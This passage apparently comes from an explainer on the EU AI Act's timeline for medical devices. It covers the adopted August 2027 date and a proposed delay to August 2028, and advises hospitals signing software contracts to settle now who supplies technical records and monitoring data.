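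As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2, 2028, so a hospital that signs a contract now should check the current legal text. A typical software contract would still be running on either date, so the hospital has reason to settle now who will supply the technical records and monitoring data.
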